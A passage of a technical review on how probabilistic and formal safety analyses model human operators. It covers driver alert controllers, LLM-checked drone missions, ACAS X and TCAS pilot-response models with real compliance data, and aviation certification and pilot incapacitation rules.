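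Feng and colleagues also propose a compromise between fixed habits and complete freedom, in which the operator's probabilities can vary within a region of plausible values and the plan must work for the worst of them. A larger region makes the plan more robust but slower. Volk and colleagues describe a related model that Storm supports, the interval Markov decision process, in which each transition probability can take any value in a given range.

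### Alerts for an inattentive driver

In *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving*, Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher (2021) used probabilistic model checking to decide when a car should alert its driver. Their project, Safe-SCAD, concerns cars that can keep themselves in lane at up to 60 kilometres per hour but may ask the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car stops, possibly on a motorway. The alerts are meant to keep drivers attentive enough that this rarely happens.

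Sensors track the driver's eye movements, heart rate and sweating. A neural network called DeepTake uses these readings and data about the car to predict whether the driver would take over, how quickly and how well. The system combines the predictions with the car's speed and rates the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive. A controller can then switch on one or both of two alerts and choose between two speeds. It acts whenever the driver's level changes, and a timer makes it act again for as long as the driver is not fully attentive.

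Calinescu and colleagues modelled the driver and the controller together as a continuous-time Markov chain. Its 48 states combine the three attentiveness levels, the eight settings of alerts and speed, and whether the controller is active. The rates at which the driver moves between levels depend on the current setting. The designer must choose which of the eight settings to apply next for each of the 16 combinations of the two lower attentiveness levels and the eight current settings, so there are 8¹⁶, or about 280 trillion, possible controllers.

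A good controller causes little nuisance, makes good progress and keeps the risk low over a four-hour journey. A genetic algorithm proposed controllers by repeatedly varying and recombining the best candidates so far, and Storm computed the three measures for each. The search took 99 seconds on a desktop computer and produced a close approximation of the Pareto-optimal set.

The only numbers in this design that come from tests are DeepTake's accuracies, which were 96 percent for predicting whether the driver would take over, 93 percent for the time and 83 percent for the quality. The Markov chain needs up to 48 driver rates, six for each setting, but the paper gives no measured values for them. Calinescu and colleagues call these rates much harder to determine than the controller's own, and they found little data on how long drivers take to become inattentive. They suggest estimating the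 rates from published studies, experiments and cars on the road. The 99-second search therefore demonstrates the method but doesn't show that a particular alert policy keeps real drivers attentive.

The chain also assumes that the controller always receives the driver's true level, although the network's estimate is sometimes wrong. Calinescu and colleagues consider the accuracy sufficient because the car can always stop safely by itself. The University of York's project summary, *Safety of shared control in autonomous driving (Safe-SCAD)*, also describes later work that combined neural network verification with automatic controller design.

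### Drivers who learn the alerts

People adapt to the policy they work under, so even with better data, probabilities measured before a system is deployed may be wrong afterwards. In *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019), software learned a model of the person's strategy from commands that people gave in simulations of a wheelchair and a drone, and then computed how the automation should adjust those commands. But people gave those commands before the automation was adjusting them, and they may steer differently once it does.

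Under its safest plan, the drone turns back from the operator's chosen road through the zone three times on average before the operator happens to pick r9. The modelled operator still chooses the same road half of the time, as if nothing had happened. A real operator would notice and might pick r9 sooner, or take manual control and fly through the zone. Optimisation makes such modelling errors more serious, because it selects whichever policy does best in the model, and a policy can do best because the model is wrong about how people will react to it.

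Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) found evidence of such adaptation on the road. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, they followed 14 drivers who were new to partial automation as they used Tesla's Autopilot for a month. If the steering wheel does not move for a while, the car shows a visual reminder. If the driver does not react, it adds sounds, and finally slows down and locks the driver out of Autopilot. The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 alerts.

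| Week | Visual reminders only, per 1,000 miles | Escalated alerts, per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 |

The drivers let the first reminder appear more often but reacted before it escalated. Around these first reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned the timing of the alerts and used the gaps for other activities. A Markov chain fitted to the first week would have predicted too few lapses and too many slow reactions for the fourth. The Safe-SCAD chain could not represent this change, because its driver rates depend on which alerts are on, not on how many the driver has already experienced.

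The study was small. Only 72 of the alerts escalated, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. The study also had no comparison group, so growing trust in the car, rather than the alerts, could explain part of the change.

Calinescu and colleagues propose collecting data from each driver after deployment, updating the rates, and generating a new controller when they change significantly. This would correct outdated rates, but the driver may then adapt to the new controller, so the process may never settle. A plan that tolerates a range of probabilities avoids constant updating, but only if the adapted behaviour stays within that range. The rate of first reminders hardly changed between weeks 3 and 4, which suggests that drivers may settle into a habit within weeks. If so, an analyst could measure behaviour after that point, but would need a separate trial of several weeks for each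 policy considered.

### Checking the vehicle and leaving out the person

*Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Choi, Pant and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of adaptation in teams of people and drones by not modelling human behaviour. A person describes a mission in ordinary language, and a large language model translates the description into signal temporal logic, a notation for requirements such as "reach the goal within 30 seconds" or "never enter this area". A program then checks whether the vehicle can meet the requirements.

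The check splits the formula into parts. For each part, it computes the set of starting states from which the vehicle can satisfy that part despite disturbances. If the vehicle's starting state is in every set, a planner looks for a route. Otherwise the program rejects the mission and passes the impossible parts to the language model, which explains the problem to the person and asks for a change.

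In one test, a virtual school bus had to reach three goals within 30 minutes, starting at 8:30. This was impossible because an obstacle, the edge of the map and a school zone closed until 9:00 cut off one of the goals. Choi and colleagues asked three language models to translate the mission and judge whether it was possible. ChatGPT-4o answered that it was, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 gave no definite answer. The check correctly rejected the mission in all three cases. Stronger models have since replaced these three, so the test is weak evidence of how well current models would judge such a mission.

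In another test, Choi and colleagues deliberately added the impossible requirement of being in two distant places at once. The check identified exactly that requirement, and the language model explained the conflict correctly. A small real drone also flew a 30-second mission that had passed the check. Splitting the formula cut the planning time for this mission from 286 seconds to 41.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that two parts of a mission may each be possible while their combination is not, so the check can pass an impossible mission. The planner would then fail to find a route. The check could also reject a possible mission, because some of the splitting rules make requirements stricter. In the drone's mission, they changed "do not enter this area before reaching the goal" to "never enter this area".

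The check also does not show that the formula means what the person intended. Llama 4's translation required the bus to visit the goals in a fixed order, which nobody had requested. ChatGPT-4o's translation closed a construction zone for the first 13 minutes, although construction was due to start the next day. Neither error mattered here because the mission was impossible anyway, but an omitted requirement could let a dangerous mission pass. The person could catch such errors by reading the formula or a translation of it back into ordinary language, much as a controller listens to a pilot's read-back. Choi and colleagues report no trial with operators, so it is not known whether operators would notice the errors.

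## How a collision-avoidance system models the pilot

Unlike Choi and colleagues, who checked only what the vehicle can do, the designers of an airborne collision-avoidance system have to account for the pilot, because the system only gives advice and the pilot has to carry it out by climbing or descending. ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, issues the same kind of vertical advisory but chooses it differently. TCAS predicts the paths of both aircraft and applies a large set of hand-written rules. ACAS X looks up the best advisory in a table computed beforehand by solving a Markov decision process, in which the pilot's response is one of the random elements.

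### A price for every alert

An early form of the model comes from Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*. One aircraft carries the system and meets an intruder that does not. Seven variables describe the state:

- the intruder's altitude relative to the equipped aircraft
- the equipped aircraft's vertical speed
- the intruder's vertical speed
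- the current advisory, and whether the pilot is following it
- the horizontal distance
- the relative horizontal speed
- the angle between the relative motion and the line joining the two aircraft

The model advances in steps of one second. At each step the system can stay silent or advise the pilot to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more. If an advisory is already active, the system can end it, reverse it, strengthen it to 2,500 feet per minute, or weaken it again. Each event has a cost:

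| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 1 |
| First advisory | 0.01 |
| Reversed advisory | 0.01 |
| Strengthened advisory | 0.009 |
| Each second without an advisory | −0.000001 |

A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The model's costs determine how it trades safety against nuisance: leaving later changes aside, a first advisory is worth issuing if it lowers the probability of a near collision by more than one percentage point.

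The computer finds the expected cost of every action in much the same way as PRISM found the drone's best routes. It starts at the moment the aircraft meet horizontally, when the cost is 1 if they are within 100 feet vertically and 0 otherwise. It then works backwards in one-second steps to 39 seconds before that moment. Because advisories change only vertical motion, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer calculate separately how long the aircraft are likely to take to meet horizontally. This keeps the tables small enough to compute in minutes.

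In flight, the system compares the stored costs every second. In one simulated encounter, the expected cost was 0.044 for advising a descent, 0.046 for giving no advisory and 0.055 for advising a climb, so the system advised a descent. With TCAS, the same advice came six seconds later, and the encounter ended in a near collision. With the earlier advisory, the aircraft passed 441 feet apart vertically.

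### Five seconds, one chance in six, or any delay up to a limit

The simplest model of the pilot has a fixed delay. The standard pilot defined by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, starts to respond five seconds after a first advisory, with a vertical acceleration of a quarter of g. TCAS times its advisories for this pilot. For later advisories, the usual assumption is a delay of three seconds and an acceleration of a third of g.

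Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer replaced the fixed delay with a constant chance of responding in each second. The chance p is 1/6 for a first advisory, beginning at the moment the system issues it. If m is the average delay, the pilot responds at once with probability p, and otherwise a second passes and the situation is the same as before. Hence

m = (1 − p)(1 + m), so m = (1 − p)/p = 5 seconds.

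If the first chance came one second after the advisory instead, the average delay would be 1/p, or six seconds. Applying the same argument to the square of the delay gives a variance of (1 − p)/p² = 30, so the standard deviation is about 5.5 seconds, slightly more than the original average of five seconds.

The probability of a delay of exactly n seconds is p(1 − p)ⁿ, which falls by a sixth with every second. The next moment is therefore always the most likely time to respond, however long the pilot has waited. The probability is 17 percent for an immediate response and 7 percent for a delay of exactly five seconds. A third of the modelled pilots take longer than five seconds, and 13 percent take longer than ten. The average delay matches the standard pilot's fixed delay, but the model also includes slower responses.

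A third option is to assume only that the pilot's delay stays within some limit, and to require the system to be safe for every delay up to that limit. This model needs no probabilities and is better suited to proof than to optimisation.

This early version of ACAS X cannot directly observe whether the pilot is responding, so it infers this from the aircraft's vertical speed, using Bayes' rule to update the probability of each possible response. In the example encounter, the estimated probability that the pilot was following the strengthened advisory took ten seconds to reach 0.95 after the response began.

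### Testing the logic on the wrong pilot

A system optimised for one kind of pilot may work badly with another. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer tested this with two versions of the random pilot. When the advisory changes, both have a 1/4 chance each second of starting to follow the new one. Until then, one pilot drops the old advisory and flies without guidance, while the other usually keeps following it. They optimised one version of the logic for each of these pilots and a third for the fixed delay, then ran all three and TCAS through half a million simulated encounters with each pilot. The encounters came from a statistical model of nine months of radar data.

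| Logic | Near collisions per 100,000 encounters, fixed-delay pilot | Pilot who drops the old advisory | Pilot who keeps following it | Encounters with an advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised for the fixed delay | 5.8 | 14.0 | 9.3 | 11.5% |
| Optimised for the pilot who drops the old advisory | 5.9 | 7.2 | 6.5 | 12.9% |
| Optimised for the pilot who keeps following it | 7.3 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 13.0% |
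| TCAS | 11.3 | 26.9 | 20.6 | 47.5% |

The logic optimised for the fixed delay has 2.4 times as many near collisions when the pilot's delay is random and the pilot drops old advisories. The logic optimised for that pilot does about as well as the first logic with the fixed-delay pilot, but it issues slightly more alerts. The small differences in the table are weak evidence, because half a million encounters at a rate of 5.8 per 100,000 contain only about 29 near collisions. The differences between TCAS and the other three are much larger.

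The test covers a narrow range of pilots. All three respond after about five seconds on average and then always accelerate as the model prescribes. None of them ignores an advisory permanently.

### Where the modelled collisions come from

A simulation of half a million encounters can miss rare sequences of events. In *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014) rebuilt the published model, which had 4.8 million states, and searched it with probabilistic model checking. The model checker PRISM could load a simplified version but not analyse it, so they wrote their own. The pilot in their model has a probability of 1/6 each second of starting to respond, or 1/5 for stronger advisories, and flies at random until then.

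The highest probability of a near collision from any starting state 40 seconds ahead was 6.9 in 10,000. Counting only the paths on which the pilot always follows the advisory at once lowered it to 2.3 in 100 million, a factor of about 30,000. Nearly all of the risk in the model therefore comes from pilots who respond late or not at all.

When the pilot responds promptly, the most likely path to a near collision begins with the equipped aircraft climbing steeply, on course to pass well above the intruder. The intruder then starts to climb too, and the system advises a descent. At that moment the intruder begins to level out, so the descent does not create enough separation.

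They also found two kinds of undesirable advice:

- **Silence before a collision.** If both aircraft are flying level at nearly the same altitude and about 12 seconds or less remain, the system may issue no advisory. von Essen and Giannakopoulou trace this to the costs. At that stage an advisory may have too little chance of helping to justify its price, but the pilot could take the silence as a sign that all is well. The probability of getting into such a situation was at most 0.3 percent from any starting state.
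- **Split advisories.** The system issues an advisory, withdraws it and then issues another. In one example, a climb advisory lasted two seconds, and a descend advisory followed a second after it ended. A slow pilot is the main cause, but this happened even with a prompt one. The costs may encourage it. With the prices given above, one silent second and a fresh advisory cost 0.009999, while a reversal costs 0.01.

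The probabilities depend on the grid that turns continuous altitudes and speeds into states. For the same logic and pilot model, von Essen and Giannakopoulou calculated an average of 4.9 near collisions per 10,000 encounters on a coarse grid and 2.9 on a much finer one. Simulating 38.8 million runs without a grid gave about 2.5. With unchanged costs, optimisation on the finer grid used the extra precision to reduce alerts, and the resulting logic allowed more near collisions. The costs therefore have to be chosen again for each grid. Von Essen and Giannakopoulou proposed a search that adjusts them until the logic meets set targets for collisions and alerts.

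### Proofs for every delay up to a limit

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. For each advisory, they worked out the region in which an intruder poses no risk of a near collision, provided that the pilot follows the advisory. They did not use the collision-avoidance system's own Markov model.

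For a climb advisory, the critical path is the lowest one that still complies. On this path, the aircraft accelerates upwards at exactly a quarter of g until it reaches the required rate, then holds that rate. Every other compliant path lies above it, so an intruder that stays at least 100 feet below this path is clear of the others too.

A delay in the pilot's response lowers the lowest path the aircraft might take. Until the delay ends, the pilot may do anything within a limit on acceleration, so in the worst case the pilot pushes in the wrong direction. Suppose the aircraft is level, the delay is three seconds and the limit is a third of g. By the end of the delay, the aircraft may have dropped 48 feet and be descending at about 1,900 feet per minute. It then drops another 64 feet before a pull of a quarter of g stops the descent. The proof covers this case and every milder one, including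 every shorter delay. It assumes perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and speeds, and an intruder that flies in a straight line at a constant vertical speed.

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) then compared these regions with the real ACAS X tables in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. They checked the thirteenth version of the table at all 648.6 billion grid points. With a three-second delay, the advisory was provably safe or had no provably safe alternative at 97.7 percent of the points. At the other 2.3 percent, about 15 billion points, a provably safe alternative existed but the table did not choose it.

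The 97.7 percent includes points where no advisory could be proved safe. The check also weights every grid point equally, however rarely aircraft are in that position, so the 2.3 percent does not measure collision risk.

One of the flagged points reveals a serious fault. The equipped aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. The intruder is 1,200 feet higher and 4,000 feet away, descending at the same rate, and the horizontal gap closes at 180 feet per second. If nobody does anything, the aircraft cross in altitude early and are about 1,000 feet apart vertically when they pass after 22 seconds. But the table issues "do not climb". A pilot who obeys at once levels off after climbing about 155 feet more, and the aircraft pass 67 feet apart vertically. The main cause was a poor estimate of the time until the aircraft meet horizontally, which the developers then worked to improve.

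Many of the other flagged points were false alarms, because the system would have corrected its first advisory a few seconds later. In response to the developers' feedback, Jeannin and colleagues defined an advisory as safeable if it is safe or if a later advisory can still make it safe. This cut the number of flagged points from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed delays and accelerations. In one remaining case, a pilot is already descending at 2,000 feet per minute, an intruder 300 feet above is descending at 3,000, and the table's advisory is to maintain the descent. The strongest descent the system can advise, 2,500 feet per minute, is not enough, but a climb would have worked.

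A smaller number of flagged points is not always better, because a point counts as a fault only if a safe option exists. A slower pilot has fewer safe options, so the number sometimes fell when the assumed delay grew.

The check covered the grid points but not the values that ACAS X interpolates between them, or the adjustments that the system makes in flight, for example near the ground. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) removed the assumption of a steady intruder by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. They proved that, under stated conditions and limits on the intruder's acceleration, the equipped aircraft always has a manoeuvre that avoids the collision. This assumes more of the pilot, who has to choose such a manoeuvre, whereas in the earlier proofs every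 compliant response is safe.

### What pilots did with real advisories

Aircraft transponders report advisories to ground radar stations, so researchers can compare these models with real responses. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) analysed 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, using a year of radar data that covered over nine million flight hours in the busiest part of European airspace.

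*Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA*, by Drozdowski and Michalski, found that pilots followed only 38 percent of the advisories, and in 58 percent of cases they did not follow the advisory or flew the opposite way. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the advisory, but pilots still did not fly almost a third correctly. Airbus breaks down the same data for climb and descend advisories into 33.7 percent flown correctly, 44.2 percent short of the required rate and 22.1 percent not flown correctly. The study's first edition, which the researchers later corrected slightly, had already raised concern about opposite responses. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a notice from the air traffic controllers' federation IFATCA, put them at 34 percent of all advisories, and FlightGlobal reported up to 22 percent for climb and descend advisories.

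Some of the weak responses may have been on time. A standard pilot in level flight needs five seconds to react and 3.1 seconds to reach the target of 1,500 feet per minute, and so is just short of it at eight seconds. The radar data updated only every four seconds, so the exact time of an advisory is also uncertain. Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added a second method that allows for the reaction time, and checked the aircraft after 12 and 16 seconds as well. Even so, pilots frequently did not fly climb and descend advisories correctly, however long the advisories lasted.

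Londner and Moss, in *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, count a pilot as compliant if the aircraft reaches 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. They cite an earlier American radar study in which pilots complied with 41 percent of climb advisories and 59 percent of descend advisories. Under their definition, the model in which a pilot has a 1/6 chance of responding each second predicts that about 93 percent of pilots in level flight comply. A somewhat longer average delay can't explain so large a gap, which suggests that many pilots decide not to follow the advisory at all.

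| Recorded response | Fixed delay | Constant chance per second | Any delay up to a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | Not covered | Covered, with long delays increasingly rare | Covered up to the limit |
| Weak | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Opposite | Not covered | Covered only by chance before the response, or while the pilot follows an old advisory | Covered until the delay ends |
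| None | Not covered | About 2 percent still waiting after 20 seconds | Not covered |

The Tupolev's crew at Überlingen made an opposite response that lasted until the collision, which none of the three models represents properly.

Pilots' responses also depend on the situation. Londner and Moss built a network of conditional probabilities from tens of thousands of American encounters. The strongest influences on pilots' responses were whether the advisory reversed the aircraft's current climb or descent, and whether the aircraft was approaching one of two parallel runways. They underestimated the collision risk when they simulated dangerous encounters using the same average response rate for every encounter.

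Using an average response rate can misstate the collision risk. Suppose two kinds of encounter are equally common. In one, 80 percent of pilots respond, and an ignored advisory leads to a collision 1 percent of the time. In the other, 40 percent respond, and an ignored advisory leads to a collision 3 percent of the time. If a followed advisory always works, the overall risk is 1 percent. Using the average response rate of 60 percent for both gives only 0.8 percent.

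An ignored advisory is often harmless. Londner and Moss cite an analysis in which 51 percent of American advisories came when the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. American crews may also disregard an advisory if they can see the other aircraft and keep clear of it, or if they think following it would be dangerous. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed* summarises a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries. They said they had not followed 15 percent of advisories, and in 45 percent of those cases the main reason was that they had seen the traffic. They reported responding in the opposite direction to 6 percent of advisories, far fewer than the radar study found. The survey relies on memory, and pilots may not realise that they responded too weakly or the wrong way.

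A designer could add pilots who never respond to the Markov decision process, but the result might be unwelcome. If only 40 percent of pilots follow an advisory, it has to lower a compliant pilot's risk by 2.5 percentage points, instead of 1, to justify the alert. The optimised system would then issue fewer advisories, including to pilots who would have followed them. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer saw a similar effect in their results. The logic optimised for the pilot who drops old advisories did not strengthen a descent in situations where the other version did, because a change would probably have made this pilot stop responding. Raising the penalty for a collision would offset this, but it would also produce more alerts for everybody.

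All of these records concern TCAS. The radar study assumed that every aircraft carried TCAS II version 7.1, which is mandatory in Europe. A joint American and European standard for ACAS Xa, the airliner version of the new system, appeared in 2018, but airlines were still using TCAS II in 2023. In the simulations, the optimised logic issued advisories in about a quarter as many encounters as TCAS. Pilots may follow a larger share of advisories when fewer are unnecessary, so compliance rates measured with TCAS may be too low for ACAS X.

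## The crew as a component that fails and recovers

The designers of ACAS X gave the pilot a probability of responding in each second. For airliner equipment that fails and returns to service, engineers use Markov models with a failure rate and a repair rate. *The Methods for Aviation Systems' Safety Analysis* (Filimonyuk, Bobrov and colleagues, 2025) treats the crew the same way, as a part of the aircraft that sometimes fails and then recovers.

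### One in a billion per flight hour

The US regulation on the safety of an airliner's equipment and systems is section 25.1309. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) advises manufacturers on how to comply with it. The guidance sorts failures by their effect and gives each class a limit on its average probability:

| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
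| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable it is.

The catastrophic limit goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. They therefore set a limit of one in 10 million per flight hour for all systems together. Checking that total for a whole aircraft was impractical, so they assumed at most 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, one in a billion. The FAA has kept the figure because aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service.

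A Markov model can show whether redundant equipment meets such a limit. Suppose an aircraft has two identical units and needs only one. Each fails at a rate λ of once per 10,000 flight hours, and mechanics replace a failed unit at a rate μ of 0.1 per hour, so a replacement takes ten flight hours on average. Let T₂ be the average time until neither unit works, starting with both working, and T₁ the same time starting with one. Then

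T₂ = 1/(2λ) + T₁ and T₁ = 1/(λ + μ) + μ/(λ + μ) × T₂, so T₂ = (3λ + μ)/(2λ²).

With these numbers, T₂ is about 5 million hours, compared with only 15,000 without repair. Repair therefore matters as much as reliability, and halving the repair time almost doubles T₂. Raising T₂ to a billion hours would require replacing a failed unit within three minutes, so a designer would instead add a third unit or use more reliable ones. The FAA recommends Markov models for systems whose changes of state are too complex for a fault tree.

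Repair cannot begin until somebody notices the failure. The FAA therefore asks manufacturers to remove hidden failures where they can and to limit how long the rest stay hidden, normally so that the chance of one being present is at most 1 in 1,000. If one more failure would then be catastrophic, that failure may occur no more than about once per million flight hours, which limits the combined probability to about one in a billion per flight hour.

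### No number for crew error

Many of these analyses depend on the crew noticing a warning and responding to it. But the FAA writes that numerical estimates of the probability of crew error are "not currently considered feasible". The manufacturer instead has to verify that the aircraft gives the warning, that crews will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to act correctly in time. Engineers, pilots and human factors specialists judge this, with simulator or flight tests in complex cases. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may assume that the crew responds successfully. Otherwise, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system.

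The calculation therefore treats the crew as a component that always works, which can change the result greatly. Suppose a failure occurs once in 100,000 flight hours and destroys the aircraft unless the crew responds. If the analysis assumes that they always respond, it counts no catastrophes from this failure. The CREAM formula gives a probability of about 1 in 100 for an execution error under neutral conditions, which would make the probability of catastrophe one in 10 million per hour, 100 times the limit. To meet the limit, crews would have to fail no more than once in 10,000 times, but the formula gives about nine times that rate even under good conditions.

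The FAA has good reason to avoid such formulas because they are so uncertain. However, if the specialists' judgement is wrong, the error will not show up in the calculation. Radar records of TCAS advisories show how specialists could misjudge pilots, who often did not correctly follow even an explicit instruction to climb or descend. The 2024 guidance also follows an instruction from Congress to have manufacturers document clearly how quickly pilots respond to certain failures. Such records could show whether a judgement was realistic.

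The FAA's severity classes and probability terms match those in the guidance of EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency. An older European text, *AMJ 25.1309*, describes numerical methods as a supplement to engineering and operational judgement.

### Five components and 32 states

Filimonyuk and colleagues model the crew as one of five components that can fail and recover. The others are the engines, the avionics, the power supply and the structural elements, which include the landing gear and the hydraulics. Each component is either working or failed, so the model has 2⁵ = 32 states. Component i fails at rate λᵢ and recovers at rate μᵢ. A differential equation for each state describes how the probability of that state changes over time, starting with all components working. The main measure of safety is the probability that all five components are working.

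The failure rates come from counts of reported events in 2022. The A-320, for example, had three crew events, so its crew fails at a rate of three per year. Filimonyuk and colleagues had no comparable records of recovery times, so they worked backwards from an assumed availability, which is the share of time a component works. In the long run, a component fails as often as it recovers. If it works for a share K of the time, then Kλ = (1 − K)μ, and K = μ/(λ + μ). They set K to 0.95 for every component, which gives

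μ = 0.95λ/0.05 = 19λ.

This step decides the result before the event counts have any effect. If the recovery rate is always 19 times the failure rate, a component works 95 percent of the time whether it fails once a year or 20 times. A component with no recorded events never fails in the model. Since the components fail and recover independently, the probability that everything works is 0.95 to the power n, where n is the number of components with at least one event. Filimonyuk and colleagues solved the equations numerically and do not mention this shortcut, but it reproduces both of the figures they state:

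| Aircraft | Events in 2022 | Components with an event | 0.95ⁿ | Figure in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 747 | 3 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Sukhoi RRJ-95 | 47 | 3 | 0.86 | Plotted only |
| Bombardier CRJ-200 | 6 | 4 | 0.81 | Plotted only |
| Airbus A-320 | 38 | 5 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The initial state hardly matters either. A component's probability of working after t years is 0.95 + 0.05 exp(−20λt), so even with one event per year it falls close to 0.95 within about two months.

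Filimonyuk and colleagues conclude that the 747 was the safest of these aircraft in 2022 and the A-320 the least safe, but their ranking reflects only how many of the five categories had at least one event. The RRJ-95, with 47 events, ranks as safer than the CRJ-200, which had six. Doubling every count for the A-320 would leave its result at 0.77, while a single crew event on a 747 would have lowered its result from 0.90 to 0.86.

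Filimonyuk and colleagues also divide the counts by one year instead of by the hours that each type flew, so the counts are not failure rates in the usual sense. A type with many aircraft in service will have more events than a rare one, even if each flight is equally safe. This doesn't affect the results above, because the size of the counts cancels out, but it would matter if the recovery rates came from data.

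The assumption also produces strange recovery times, because a component that fails more often recovers faster. The A-320's crew, with three events, takes about six days to recover on average. The CRJ-200's crew, with one event, takes 19 days, and the A-320's structural elements, with 23 events, take 20 hours. None of these times describes what happens in a cockpit, where a crew has seconds or minutes to notice a missed mode change.

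Filimonyuk and colleagues describe the crew's condition in terms of sight, hearing, physical ability and attention. They illustrate this with an event tree of 13 kinds of migraine and tension headache, but they do not use the tree in their calculation, where the crew's rate is just the number of crew events. By this calculation, the A-320's crew is out of action 5 percent of the time.

The same 32 states could give a more meaningful estimate with measured recovery times for each component. The model would still treat the crew and the equipment as independent, even though a technical failure gives the crew more work and more chances to make a mistake. For this reason, the FAA tells manufacturers to consider the errors crews might make after a failure.

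### The 1 percent rule

A constant failure rate makes more sense for sudden illness. A heart attack or seizure doesn't depend on which mode the autopilot is in, and a pilot can't get better at avoiding one with practice, the way drivers got better with their car's alerts. The risk rises with age but barely changes over a single flight.

This argument covers only part of what doctors call incapacitation. *Report on Pilot Incapacitation Management* (Rutten, Roelen and colleagues, 2024) cites a rate of up to 0.45 medical incapacitations per million flight hours, but found no reliable data on partial incapacitation, because pilots do not report it systematically. In surveys, airline pilots most often named stomach and bowel trouble as the cause of incapacitation, which usually leaves them time to hand over control. Fatigue builds up over hours, so a constant rate does not suit it.

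Aviation doctors use a constant rate to decide whether a pilot with a medical condition may fly. *Flight Crew Incapacitation*, a chapter of ICAO's medical manual, derives the threshold in these steps:

1. Fatal accidents from all causes should happen no more than once per 10 million flight hours.
2. Human failure may account for a tenth of that risk, and medical incapacitation for a tenth of human failure. Illness may therefore cause one fatal accident per billion hours.
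3. A year has 8,760 hours, so a pilot with a 1 percent chance of incapacitation per year has a rate of 0.01/8,760, or 1.14 per million hours.
4. Only 10 percent of a one-hour flight is critical, namely the first and last three minutes.
5. If one pilot becomes incapacitated during a critical period, the other fails to take over once in 100 times.

The result is 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 × 0.01, or 1.14 fatal accidents per billion hours, rounded to one under the rule. A pilot whose risk is above 1 percent a year may not fly in a two-pilot crew. The target equals the limit for a catastrophic equipment failure, and regulators derived both by dividing up an overall accident rate.

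The number in step 5 comes from a British airline's simulator study published in 1984. Pilots pretended to become subtly incapacitated at critical moments in more than 1,300 simulator sessions. Nothing else went wrong in about 800 of these sessions, and 1 in 400 of those ended in a simulated crash. The rule uses 1 in 100 because crews in a simulator may expect something to happen.

The second pilot also has a role in step 4. Ignoring the other 90 percent of the flight assumes that a healthy colleague always takes over successfully outside the critical periods. Greenhaw and Tvaryanas (2023), in *Refreshing the "1% Rule"*, a presentation from the FAA's medical institute, make this explicit with the formula

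fatal accidents per hour = N × (P × a + (1 − P) × b),

where N is the incapacitation rate, P the critical share of the flight, and a and b the chances that an incapacitation leads to a fatal accident during the critical and non-critical periods. The rule sets a to 0.01 and b to 0. Greenhaw and Tvaryanas list both values among its weakest assumptions. They also updated the rule for two-hour flights, of which they counted 3 percent as critical, and obtained 0.35 fatal accidents per billion hours. At the time, the FAA did not use the rule.

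### The same calculation with one pilot

If a pilot flies alone and nothing else can land the aircraft, every incapacitation is fatal. Both a and b are then 1, and the accident rate equals the incapacitation rate, 1.14 per million hours, which is more than a thousand times the target. To meet it, the pilot's risk of incapacitation would have to be below 0.0009 percent a year, or one in 114,000, which no medical examination could establish. The ICAO chapter therefore states that the rule "cannot apply to a solo pilot" in public transport. An automatic system that landed the aircraft safely in 999 out of 1,000 such cases would restore the original result.

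Manufacturers have proposed a less drastic change, in which both pilots fly the takeoff and landing and take turns sleeping during the cruise. Suppose a flight lasts ten hours, one pilot is alone at the controls for five of them, and the critical period is still six minutes, or 1 percent of the flight. The accident rate is then N × (0.01 × 0.01 + 0.5 × q), where q is the chance that an incapacitation ends in a fatal accident while the other pilot is asleep.

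| Crew | Assumption | Fatal accidents per billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| Two pilots, one-hour flight | The rule's own values | 1.1 |
| One pilot throughout | No backup | 1,140 |
| One pilot for half of a ten-hour flight | q = 1 in 100 | 5.8 |
| One pilot for half of a ten-hour flight | q = 1 in 1,000 | 0.7 |

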